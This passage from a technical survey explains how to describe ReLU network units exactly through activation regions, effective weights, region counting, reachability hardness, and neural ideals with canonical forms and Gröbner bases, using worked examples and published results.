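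Researchers call such a set of images a linear region, but they define the term differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in use, which can give different counts for the same network. Here, "piece" means an activation region, the set of all inputs that produce a given on/off pattern, because this definition is the most convenient for describing units. Each earlier unit contributes one inequality to the piece, requiring its pre-activation to be above zero if the pattern has it on and at most zero if the pattern has it off. A piece is therefore convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its images.

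The on-set of a deep unit is a union of such pieces, each restricted to the part where the unit's own pre-activation is above zero. Stargalla and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, which may be negative. Its three first-layer units have pre-activations x, y and −y. One second-layer unit subtracts the first and third outputs from the second. If the first two units are on and the third is off, x and y are both positive and the second-layer unit's pre-activation is y − x, so it is on where y > x. If only the second unit is on, x ≤ 0 and y > 0, so the pre-activation is y and the second-layer unit is on throughout. It is off for every other pattern of first-layer units.

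The procedure thus gives "x > 0 and y > x, or x ≤ 0 and y > 0". The two parts together form a single convex set, "y > 0 and y > x", so a list of pieces, though exact, isn't always the shortest exact description.

### Computing the effective weights

The weights and a single run of the network are enough to find the piece that contains a given image and the formula that holds there. Let W₁, W₂, … be the weight matrices of the layers, with one row per unit, and let b₁, b₂, … be the lists of biases.

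1. Run the image through the network and record which hidden units are on.
2. For each layer k, form a matrix Dₖ with the units' states, 1 for on and 0 for off, along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Dₖ sets the rows of the "off" units to zero.
3. Start with M₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁. For each later layer, compute Mₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁ and cₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + bₖ.
4. For every image x in the piece, the pre-activations in layer k are Mₖx + cₖ. A unit's row of Mₖ contains its effective weights, one per pixel, and its entry in cₖ is its effective bias.
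5. Write the inequality for each unit in the earlier layers. Together they define the piece. Add "above zero" for the unit of interest.

Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, give another way to interpret the effective weights. Each path from a pixel to the unit that passes only through units that are on contributes the product of the weights along it. The unit's effective weight for that pixel is the sum of these products, so switching off an earlier unit removes the contribution of every path through it.

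Many of the inequalities in step 5 are usually redundant, because the others already imply them. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) test each inequality with a linear program, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. They loosen the inequality slightly and keep the rest unchanged. The inequality is redundant if no input that satisfies this new set violates the original version.

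### The two-pixel unit

The two-pixel edge detector has a ReLU version with two first-layer units and one second-layer unit, whose pre-activation is

z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5

The rows of W₁ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the first-layer biases are zero. The second-layer unit has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5.

Suppose the left pixel is 0.9 and the right pixel is 0.2. The first-layer pre-activations are 0.7 and −0.7, so only the first unit, h₁, is on. Setting the second row of W₁ to zero leaves (1, −1) and (0, 0), and multiplying by (1, 1) gives effective weights of 1 and −1. The effective bias is −0.5. The formula gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the network, and the edge unit is on. The same steps for every pattern give the full description:

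| h₁ | h₂ | Where the pattern occurs | Pre-activation of the edge unit | Where the edge unit is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | −0.5 | nowhere |
| on | on | nowhere | none | nowhere |

The edge unit is on when "x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 or x₂ − x₁ > 0.5", which means the pixels differ by more than half the full range. If we plot all pairs of pixel values as a square, the on-set is two triangles in opposite corners, which together cover a quarter of the area.

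This on-set is not convex, because the unit is on for a white pixel beside a black one, in either order, but off for the pair of mid-greys halfway between. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" always describe a convex set, so describing this unit requires an "or". Gaines and Bi follow earlier work in calling the boundary of a deep unit a "bent hyperplane", because it can bend wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. The boundary can also have separate parts, and here it consists of two parallel lines.

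On black-or-white inputs, the pixels differ by 0 or 1. The pre-activation is −0.5 when they are equal and 0.5 when they are not, so the description reduces to "the pixels differ", as in the truth table for the step version.

### Effective weights in trained classifiers

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, an early method based on this procedure. OpenBox runs each training image through the network and records the on/off pattern. For each new pattern, it stores the inequalities for that piece and the linear classifier the network applies there. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of training images and the number of pixels.

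They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 grey images of clothing. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and another coats from pullovers. Each had hidden layers of eight and two units, so it could produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The 8,000 training images produced 78 patterns in the first network and 23 in the second.

Chu and colleagues explain these low numbers by correlations between the units. That may be true of the training images, but the counts of 78 and 23 include only the pieces that clothing images fall in, and the networks may have more. Eight linear conditions on 784 pixels hardly ever conflict, so if pixel values had no limits, the first layer alone would almost certainly produce all 256 of its patterns.

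The researchers compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's predictions on altered copies of one image. On 600 test images from each task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, greatly so for coats and pullovers, and some were not valid probabilities. OpenBox also gave about half of the images exactly the same weights as their nearest neighbour, because both images lay in the same piece.

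The exact weights for coats and pullovers were cluttered and hard to read, so Chu and colleagues trained further networks whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Test accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7% compared with 86.8%, and the weights now highlighted collars and shoulders. One piece contained over 98% of the training images, so this network behaved as a single linear classifier for most clothing.

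They also drew the coefficients of the inequalities that bound each piece. These coefficients are the effective weights of individual hidden units, so this part of the study comes closest to describing what a hidden unit detects. In the constrained boot-and-bag network, they reported that one first-layer unit's weights show the features of an ankle boot. But their table of pieces implies that this unit was on for all 4,000 boots and for 3,997 of the 4,000 bags, so "detects boots" would be a poor description of when it is on. Whether the unit is on depends on both its weights and its bias, and a picture of the weights leaves out the bias.

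The same approach applies to convolutional networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many weights repeat, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, acts for a given image like a matrix that selects those values. *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021) uses this to compute effective weights for any unit in a convolutional network, including networks with shortcuts that skip layers. It treats all the network's biases as extra inputs, so each unit's result has one part for the image and one for the biases. It also folds batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, into the weights and biases after training.

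They tested three networks that were 89.5% to 91.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every layer after the first, they compared each unit's weighted sum in the original network with the value from the effective weights. Across 10,000 test images, more than 99.97% of the values in each layer agreed to within 1%, and the researchers attribute the differences to rounding. The checks took about 25, 778 and 625 hours of computing.

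The result is a separate set of weights for each image. Finding which other images share those weights would still require writing out the inequalities that bound the piece, including those for max pooling, where the selected entry must stay the largest in its window.

### Which patterns occur and which equations the outputs obey

Recent algebraic work reverses the setting: it fixes the on/off patterns and lets the weights vary. Alexandr and Montúfar ask which polynomial equations the outputs must then satisfy. In their simplest example, a network without biases has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and only the first hidden unit is on. Both outputs are then multiples of that one unit's output. If the multiples are 3 and 5 and the hidden unit outputs p for one image and q for another, the network outputs (3p, 5p) and (3q, 5q). The product 3p × 5q always equals 3q × 5p. In general,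 if y₁₁ and y₂₁ are the two outputs for the first image and y₁₂ and y₂₂ those for the second, then

y₁₁y₂₂ − y₁₂y₂₁ = 0

whatever the weights are. The set of all solutions to a collection of polynomial equations is a variety, so the researchers call their objects ReLU varieties. For images that share a pattern in a larger network without biases, the number of such equations depends on the hidden layer with the fewest units on. If that layer has r units on, the matrix of outputs has rank at most r, so every determinant of size r + 1 taken from it is zero.

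In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study which patterns occur for given weights, again without biases. They count only patterns whose pieces have full dimension, which leaves out thin slices such as the line x₁ = x₂. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove exactly when small changes to the weights leave the set of patterns unchanged. With two inputs and at least two hidden units, this happens if and only if no hidden unit's list of weights is zero or a multiple of another's.

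The hidden layer of the two-pixel unit fails this test because (−1, 1) is −1 times (1, −1). If the first list of weights becomes (1, −0.9), a left pixel of 0.95 and a right pixel of 1 switch on both hidden units, which no input could do before. A tiny change in one weight can therefore add a new piece to the exact list.

Finkel and colleagues also find a complete set of equations for a large class of networks with one hidden layer, a problem that Alexandr and Montúfar had left open. Crossing a hidden unit's boundary changes the matrix of effective weights by the same amount everywhere, the product of the unit's outgoing and incoming weights. The equations that express these facts generate all the others. The effective weights can vary in n₁(n₀ + n₂ − 1) independent ways for n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs. With 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, that is 50,752, which is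 64 fewer than the number of weights. The difference is one per hidden unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the output nor the unit's on-set.

A related paper, *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025), translates the pieces of bias-free networks with rational weights into another branch of algebraic geometry. These theorems concern what a network of a given shape can compute. They can't be used to identify a unit as an edge detector or anything else, and the equations hold equally for a trained network and one with random weights that produces the same patterns.

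### How many pieces there are

Each ReLU unit has two states, so N hidden units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns. Geometry often reduces this number. With one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, the number of full-dimensional pieces is at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 16 units and four inputs, the sum is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517, far below 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Gaines and Bi counted every piece in small networks that they had trained on artificial data, and found exactly this number. Their averages for deeper networks show how quickly it grows:

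| Hidden layers of 16 units | Pieces with 4 inputs | Pieces with 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | about 42,000 | about 269,000 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | about 1.8 million |
| 4 | about 624,000 | about 5 million |

Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Once there are at least as many inputs as first-layer units, the sum above equals 2ⁿ, so the geometry no longer rules out any pattern. If pixel values had no limits, the 64 first-layer units in the MNIST classifier of Yerrapati and colleagues would almost certainly produce all 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 billion billion, and a second-layer unit could have a different linear formula for each one. Restricting pixels to their actual range removes some of these pieces, but there is no reason to expect the remaining list to be manageable.

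Networks typically have fewer pieces than the worst case allows. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that for random weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. When units far outnumber inputs, the average for the whole space grows at most like the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. This limit is low enough to be useful with five inputs, but it is little help with 784.

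Gaines and Bi list pieces by starting from the pattern of any one input and using the linear programs described above to find its neighbours, the patterns that differ in a single unit. They then repeat this from each neighbour. Even on simplified problems, this soon became impractical. For CIFAR-10, they examined only the last two hidden layers, with 64 units each, and treated a list of ten hidden values as the input instead of the photograph. They stopped after 8 million pieces, before the list was complete. They also could not complete the search for a housing-price network with eight inputs and 128 units.

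Counting the pieces without listing them is no easier in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that an exact count is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's output has more than one linear piece. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) instead estimate the number by sampling patterns, which helps to compare networks but doesn't describe any unit.

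### Whether a deep unit can switch on at all

For a first-layer unit, as for a binarised one, checking a single image is enough. In this case, it is the image in which every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every other pixel is 0. For a deeper unit, solving one linear program can answer the question within a single piece, but there may be exponentially many pieces to try.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input to a network leads to an output in a specified range, and that the problem remains NP-hard when all activations are ReLU. No known algorithm therefore solves it efficiently in every case. The hardness proof reduces 3SAT to this problem. 3SAT asks whether any true-or-false assignment satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

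A short construction shows the idea for a hidden unit in the second layer. Let each pixel stand for one variable, with white for true and black for false. Give the unit a bias of 0.5 and let it subtract two kinds of penalty, both of which first-layer ReLU units can supply:

- For each pixel, subtract xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). This is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only for a black or white pixel.
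- For each condition, subtract a term that is 1 if black-or-white pixels violate the condition and 0 if they satisfy it. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", that term is ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

If some assignment satisfies every condition, the matching image has no penalties and the unit's pre-activation is 0.5, so it is on. If no assignment does, every black-or-white image has a penalty of at least 1. Grey pixels don't lower this minimum, because moving a pixel away from black or white adds at least as much penalty for greyness as it removes for a violated condition. The pre-activation is therefore at most −0.5 for every image. The unit can switch on exactly when the conditions have a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether it can switch on would also solve 3SAT quickly.

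ReLU units make it difficult to determine whether any image can switch a given unit on. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a single linear program is enough when a network has no ReLU units, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies their number as the parameter that makes the problem hard. These results concern the worst case. For most trained units, a training image that switches the unit on is enough to answer the question. The hard cases are units that have stayed off for every image tried.

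### Using the piece around one image

A single piece is easy to compute even when the full list is long. It has at most one inequality for each earlier hidden unit, and matrix multiplication produces all of them. Gaines and Bi prove that a piece has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. For an image of 784 pixels, that bound is 1,568, although they found that pieces containing training data tend to have more neighbours than average.

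The description is exact for every image in the piece, tested or not. It shows how much a pixel can change before the unit switches off. In the example with pixels of 0.9 and 0.2, the right pixel can rise to just under 0.4 if the left stays the same. A linear program can also find the unit's lowest pre-activation in the piece. If that value is above zero, the piece's inequalities alone guarantee that the unit is on throughout the piece, much as a prime implicant does for black-or-white pixels.

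Chu and colleagues tested whether such local weights identify the pixels that matter. They set the most heavily weighted pixels of each image to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the predictions more, and reversed the label more often, than zeroing the same number chosen by LIME. They tested the weights for the network's output, but a hidden unit's effective weights come from the same calculation and could be tested the same way.

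A set of these pieces can also partly describe a hidden unit. One takes the pieces that contain a dataset's images, keeps the part of each where the unit is on, and joins these parts with "or". The resulting description is exact for every image in those pieces, including images outside the dataset. If a new image falls outside the pieces, running the network on it once gives the pattern for the missing piece.

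## Writing on/off conditions as polynomials: neural ideals

Linear inequalities describe a unit in terms of pixel brightness. If we record every pixel and unit as 0 or 1, polynomials can also describe the unit and show how several units constrain one another. For example, in the small binarised network of Bertossi and León, hidden unit h₂ is on exactly when h₃ is off. Neural ideals are a systematic way to find all such constraints from a list of the on/off patterns that occur.

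### From brain cells to codewords

The method comes from neuroscience. A place cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is in a particular area, called the cell's receptive field. An experimenter can map this field by tracking the rat while recording the cell, but the brain can't observe the rat from outside. Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2013), in *The neural ring*, therefore asked what one can infer about the surroundings from the firing patterns alone. For example, if two cells never fire together, their receptive fields don't overlap, and if one cell fires only when another does, its field lies inside the other's. The researchers introduced neural ideals to extract all facts of this kind. For a unit in an image classifier, the receptive field in this sense is the on-set.

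A codeword is the list of 0s and 1s that records which units are on for one input, and a neural code is the set of codewords that occur over a domain. In the first section's example, the step unit h₁ is on when at least one of two pixels is white, and the step unit h₂ is on when both are. Two black pixels give the codeword 00, one white pixel gives 10, and two white pixels give 11. The codeword 01 never occurs, so the neural code is {00, 10, 11}. A neural code does not record how often each codeword occurs or how strongly each unit responds.

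### Pseudo-monomials, ideals and the canonical form

A pseudo-monomial is a product of factors x or (1 − x) that uses each variable at most once. The pseudo-monomial (1 − h₁)h₂ equals 1 when h₁ is off and h₂ is on, and 0 otherwise, so it singles out the missing codeword 01. With three variables, x(1 − y)z equals 1 only on 101, while the shorter product x(1 − y) equals 1 on both 100 and 101.

An ideal is a set of polynomials that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any polynomial. A subset of its members generates the ideal if these two operations can produce every other member from that subset. The neural ideal of a code is the ideal generated by the pseudo-monomials of all the missing codewords. The arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and subtraction is the same as addition.

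Each generator equals 0 on every codeword that occurs, and sums and products preserve this, so every polynomial in the neural ideal is 0 on the whole code. The generator for each missing codeword equals 1 on that codeword, so one can recover the code from the ideal. *Neural Codes and the Factor Complex* (2019) adds that any ideal generated by pseudo-monomials is the neural ideal of some code.

The original generators contain every variable, but the ideal usually also contains shorter products. Suppose a code on three units lacks only 100 and 101. The generators are x(1 − y)(1 − z) and x(1 − y)z, and their sum is x(1 − y), because (1 − z) + z = 1. The Quine–McCluskey method makes the same simplification when it merges 100 and 101 into 10–. A pseudo-monomial in the ideal is minimal if removing any of its factors gives a product outside the ideal. The canonical form is the list of all minimal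 pseudo-monomials, which here is just x(1 − y).

The results of Curto and colleagues imply that a pseudo-monomial belongs to the neural ideal exactly when every pattern on which it equals 1 is missing from the code. We can therefore read each item in the canonical form as a fact about on-sets.

### Three types of relation

Curto and colleagues call the items in a canonical form relations and sort them into three types:

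| Type | Factors | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only x | These units are never all on together | xy: the on-sets of x and y don't overlap |
| 2 | both x and (1 − x) | When all units of the first kind are on, at least one of the second kind is on | x(1 − y): the on-set of x lies inside that of y |
| 3 | only (1 − x) | At least one of these units is always on | (1 − x)(1 − y): the two on-sets cover the whole domain |

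The units h₁ and h₂ give the type 2 relation h₂(1 − h₁), since at least one pixel is white whenever both are. Two units a and b with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ give examples of the other types. If they are ReLU units, they are never both on, so the canonical form is the type 1 relation ab. If they are step units, both are on when the pixels are equal and exactly one is on otherwise, so the canonical form is the type 3 relation (1 − a)(1 − b).

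Because every relation is minimal, it also shows that some combinations of units do occur. The relation xyz means that the three units are never all on, but each pair is on together for some input. If a pair were never on together, a shorter relation would have replaced xyz.

Curto and colleagues work through a code for five cells in which 13 of the 32 possible codewords occur. The 19 missing codewords give 19 generators with five factors each, but the canonical form has only six relations:

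- x₁x₃x₅: cells 1, 3 and 5 never all fire together, although each pair does.
- x₂x₅, x₁x₄ and x₂x₄: the two cells in each of these pairs never fire together.
- x₁x₃(1 − x₂): when cells 1 and 3 both fire, so does cell 2.
- x₄(1 − x₃)(1 − x₅): when cell 4 fires, so does cell 3 or cell 5.

From these relations they drew five overlapping convex regions in a plane that produce exactly this code. Intervals on a line could not produce it, because three intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point, which contradicts the first relation. This assumes convexity. If the regions can have any shape, every code is possible in any number of dimensions.

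In Bertossi and León's network, the three hidden units produce only the codewords 110, 010, 101 and 001 over the eight inputs. The canonical form consists of h₂h₃ and (1 − h₂)(1 − h₃), which means h₂ and h₃ are never both on or both off. Neither polynomial includes h₁, so h₁ can be on or off whichever of the other two is on.

A canonical form can contain relations that follow from others. Suppose x, y and z are on when a grey pixel is brighter than 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. The canonical form consists of x(1 − y), y(1 − z) and x(1 − z). The third is redundant, because

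x(1 − z) = (1 − z) · x(1 − y) + x · y(1 − z)

The list is nevertheless unique for each code, which makes it easy to compare codes.

### The canonical form of a single unit

We can describe what one unit detects by including its input pixels as variables. It follows from the definitions that the result is a list of the unit's prime implicants and the smallest conditions that keep it off.

Suppose a unit h has n black-or-white pixels as inputs. Each of the 2ⁿ pixel patterns gives one codeword, made up of the n pixel values followed by the state of h. The missing codewords are the same pixel patterns followed by the wrong value of h. Let P be any product of pixel factors, such as x₁(1 − x₂).

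- P alone is never in the neural ideal, because every pixel pattern occurs. Every relation in the canonical form therefore contains either h or (1 − h).
- P(1 − h) is in the ideal exactly when the unit is never off for an input that satisfies P. In other words, P guarantees that the unit is on. The product is minimal exactly when the guarantee needs every pixel in P, which makes P a prime implicant.
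- Ph is in the ideal exactly when P guarantees that the unit is off. It is minimal when P is a smallest such guarantee.

The first step relies on the fact that we could drop the factor (1 − h) from P(1 − h) only if P itself were in the ideal.

For the two-pixel edge unit, which is on when exactly one pixel is white, the codewords are 000, 101, 011 and 110, in the order x₁, x₂, h. None of the four missing codewords can merge with another, so the canonical form has four relations:

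- x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − h): a white left pixel and a black right pixel turn the unit on.
- (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − h): a black left pixel and a white right pixel turn it on.
- x₁x₂h: two white pixels keep it off.
- (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)h: two black pixels keep it off.

The unit that is on when at least one pixel is white needs only three polynomials: x₁(1 − h), x₂(1 − h) and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)h.

The three-input unit from the section on pixel combinations, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, has eight missing codewords. They merge into six relations:

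| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AB(1 − h) | A and B white: on |
| A(1 − C)(1 − h) | A white and C black: on |
| B(1 − C)(1 − h) | B white and C black: on |
| (1 − A)(1 − B)h | A and B black: off |
| (1 − A)Ch | A black and C white: off |
| (1 − B)Ch | B black and C white: off |

The first three are the prime implicants already found, and the last three correspond to the prime implicates. For example, "A or B" is necessary for the unit to be on, so the unit must be off when A and B are both black.

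The canonical form contains every prime implicant, so it can be just as long. The unit that needs at least 13 white pixels in a 5 by 5 patch has 5,200,300 prime implicants, and the same number of conditions keep it off, one for each choice of 13 black pixels. Its canonical form therefore has 10,400,600 relations, each with 14 factors. For a single step unit, none of these relations is redundant. Each prime implicant is the only one that covers some input, so at the matching missing codeword its relation equals 1 and all the others equal 0, which means no combination of the others can produce it.

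Deeper units can have redundant relations. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) gives the example of a formula with three prime implicants: "b and not c", "a and c", and "a and b". An exact description doesn't need "a and b", because every input that satisfies it also satisfies one of the others. It is still useful when a and b are known to be white and c is unknown, since only "a and b" then guarantees that the unit is on. If a short description matters more than a complete list of prime implicants, we need the smallest set that still gives the whole function. Finding it is an old problem in circuit design, and *A Canonical Partition of the Primes of Logic Functions* (2013) presents algorithms that split it into smaller, separate problems.

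### Building the canonical form one codeword at a time

The original algorithm of Curto and colleagues first splits the code into the largest possible blocks, in which some variables are fixed and the others are free. A pseudo-monomial is 0 on an entire block only if one of its factors is. For each block, the algorithm therefore picks a factor that is 0 on that block. It multiplies the chosen factors and repeats this for every combination of choices, then removes products that are always 0 or are multiples of shorter ones. The five-cell code has seven blocks with three fixed values each, so the algorithm forms 3⁷ = 2,187 products to find six relations.

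Petersen, Youngs and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Ideals in SageMath*, replaced this with an iterative algorithm. It starts with a single codeword, for which the canonical form has one relation per variable. If the codeword is 000, these are x₁, x₂ and h, because each variable has only ever been 0. The algorithm then adds each new codeword c as follows:

1. Keep every relation that equals 0 on c.
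2. Multiply each relation that equals 1 on c by every single factor that equals 0 on c, one at a time.
3. Discard any product that contains both x and (1 − x) for the same variable, and any multiple of a relation kept in step 1.

For the edge unit, the second codeword is 101. The relation x₂ equals 0 on it and stays, but x₁ and h equal 1. The single factors that equal 0 on 101 are (1 − x₁), x₂ and (1 − h). Multiplying x₁ by the first gives x₁(1 − x₁), which is always 0, and multiplying it by the second gives a multiple of x₂. Only x₁(1 − h) remains. In the same way, h leads to (1 − x₁)h. The full calculation is:

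| Codeword added | Relations kept | Relations removed | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | none | x₁, x₂, h |
| 101 | x₂ | x₁, h | x₁(1 − h), (1 − x₁)h |
| 011 | x₁(1 − h) | x₂, (1 − x₁)h | x₁x₂, x₂(1 − h), (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)h |
| 110 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)h | x₁(1 − h), x₁x₂, x₂(1 − h) | x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − h), (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − h), x₁x₂h |

The last row, with its kept and new relations together, contains the four relations found above.

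Each intermediate result describes the unit only on the inputs processed so far. After three codewords, the relations x₁(1 − h), x₂(1 − h) and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)h describe a unit that is on when at least one pixel is white. The remaining relation, x₁x₂, holds because no input so far has had two white pixels. The fourth input contradicts three of these relations, and the algorithm replaces each with a longer one. Similarly, when a code is sampled from a dataset, a relation may hold only because the dataset contains no counterexample.

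### How long the computation takes

Petersen and colleagues timed their algorithm on a laptop with 100 random codes of each size:

| Number of units | Mean time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |
| 5 | 0.0076 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| 7 | 0.298 | 0.621 |
| 8 | 1.964 | 4.011 |
| 9 | 24.86 | 39.28 |
| 10 | 237.45 | 350.5 |

The original algorithm is far slower than the iterative one. For one code with five units and 19 codewords, the original took 1 hour and 8 minutes, while the iterative algorithm took 0.01 seconds. On another five-unit code, the original ran out of memory and the iterative one finished in 0.0089 seconds.

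Even so, each additional unit multiplied the mean time by about 5 to 13. If the factor stayed near 10, the computation for a random code on 16 units would take more than seven years. Codes from trained networks are not random, and the time depends heavily on the code. With eight units, the fastest computation took less than a millisecond. When the method describes a single unit, the pixels also count as variables, so ten variables cover only nine pixels and the unit itself, as with a 3 by 3 filter on a black-or-white image.

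No faster general method appears to have replaced these algorithms. Youngs (2014), in a dissertation also called *The neural ring*, presents two algorithms for computing the canonical form, with MATLAB code. *Properties of graphs of neural codes* (2024) still explains an algorithm by Youngs in detail. Software for finding prime implicants can also compute the canonical form, because for any code the canonical form is the list of prime implicants of the function that equals 1 on the missing codewords.

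### What Gröbner bases add

A Gröbner basis is another set of generators for an ideal. It depends on a chosen ordering of the terms, such as one that puts h before x₁ and x₁ before x₂. Dividing a polynomial by the basis leaves a unique remainder, which is 0 exactly when the polynomial belongs to the ideal. Unlike a canonical form, a Gröbner basis can contain polynomials that are not pseudo-monomials, and these are sometimes much shorter.

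Petersen and colleagues give the example of a code with codewords 001, 010 and 110. For units a, b and c, the canonical form has four relations: bc, (1 − b)(1 − c), a(1 − b) and ac. After replacing squares such as b² with b, which makes no difference for 0s and 1s, they obtain a Gröbner basis with only two polynomials, ac and b + c + 1. Modulo 2, the second is 0 exactly when one of b and c is on and the other is off, a condition that takes two relations in the canonical form, bc and (1 − b)(1 − c).

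The four relations of the two-pixel edge unit sum to x₁ + x₂ + h, and with the same rule for squares, this one polynomial generates all four. *Gröbner Bases of Neural Ideals* (Garcia, García Puente and colleagues, 2018) shows how to read such sums. If x₁ + x₂ + h belongs to a neural ideal, then whenever one of the three variables is 1, at least one of the others is too, and all three are never 1 together, which is exactly what the four relations state. The paper also shows that a sum of two pseudo-monomials means that the two conditions always hold for the same inputs. For a code with only the codewords 00 and 11, x₁ + x₂ shows that the two on-sets are equal, whereas the canonical form gives two containments, x₁(1 − x₂) and x₂(1 − x₁).

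For any single unit over all inputs, an ordering that ranks h above every product of pixels gives a Gröbner basis with just one polynomial, apart from the rules for squares. That polynomial is h plus the unit's own formula modulo 2. For the three-input unit, it is

h + A + B + AB + AC + BC

This is the polynomial from the section on pixel combinations, with h added. It can be long; for the 25-pixel unit with a threshold of 13, it has about 15 million terms.

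Garcia and colleagues prove that if the canonical form is a Gröbner basis for one ordering, it is one for every ordering. This happens exactly when every reduced Gröbner basis consists only of pseudo-monomials. Two examples are a code with only one missing codeword, such as the code of h₁ and h₂, and a code in which switching off any unit in a codeword gives another codeword. But if two relations have the same highest-degree term, the canonical form is not a Gröbner basis. All four relations of the edge unit have the highest-degree term x₁x₂h when multiplied out, so its canonical form and Gröbner basis must differ. The same is true of the three-input unit, where both AB(1 − h) and (1 − A)(1 − B)h contain ABh.

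Gröbner bases are often quicker to compute than the canonical form. In Petersen and colleagues' results for random codes with six units, Gröbner bases took 0.005 seconds on average and the canonical form took 0.049. (Garcia and colleagues list 0.108 seconds for the canonical form, but that matches the longest time, not the mean.) With nine units, Gröbner bases took around 3 seconds on average but close to 10 hours for some codes, whereas no canonical form took longer than 40 seconds. Because every pseudo-monomial in these Gröbner bases also belongs to the canonical form, Garcia and colleagues suggest using Gröbner bases to speed up the search for relations. They also hope to build results for large codes from those for smaller ones.

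### Which codes a single layer can produce

Some codes cannot come from the first hidden layer of any network. If pixel brightness can take any value in a range, the on-set of every first-layer ReLU unit is the part of a half-space that lies within that range. Itskov, Kunin and Rosen (2018) study these codes, which they call hyperplane codes, in *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex*.

A code from Curto and colleagues illustrates the restriction. Three units produce every pattern except 111 and 001, so the canonical form is x₁x₂x₃ and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃. Unit 3 is therefore on only when exactly one of units 1 and 2 is on. Three first-layer ReLU units cannot produce this code. Along the straight line from an image with pattern 101 to one with pattern 011, unit 3 stays on because its on-set is convex, while unit 1 switches off and unit 2 switches on. If units 1 and 2 switch at different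 points, both are on or both are off in between, which gives 111 or 001. If they switch at the same point, both have a pre-activation of 0 there and are off, which gives 001.

A second-layer unit can behave like unit 3. For example, the ReLU version of the two-pixel edge unit is on only when exactly one of its two first-layer units is on, and its on-set is two separate triangles. More generally, Itskov and colleagues note that two-layer networks may produce any code.

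Half-spaces satisfy a stronger condition than convexity, because the set of images that leave a first-layer unit off is also convex. Itskov and colleagues give a four-unit code with 11 codewords from four convex regions in a plane. In this code, exactly one of units 3 and 4 is on whenever unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, and both cases occur. If the on-sets were half-spaces, the images with unit 1 on and unit 2 off would form a convex set, and the argument about the line between two images would rule the code out. With other convex regions, that set need not be convex.

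The researchers mainly consider stable codes, which stay the same when the weights and biases change slightly. The code of the ReLU units with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ is not stable. Raising both biases slightly turns both units on when the pixels are equal, so the relation ab no longer holds. Exchanging "on" and "off" for any unit in a stable hyperplane code gives another stable hyperplane code, so the code must pass every test for convexity after every possible exchange. Itskov and colleagues show that a single condition on the polar complex covers all but one of the obstructions known at the time. The polar complex is a geometric object with two corners for each unit, one for "on" and one for "off". These tests can rule a code out, but passing them does not prove that some layer produces it. The argument also does not carry over directly to black-or-white images, because there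 are no intermediate images between them.

### Measuring how complicated a code is

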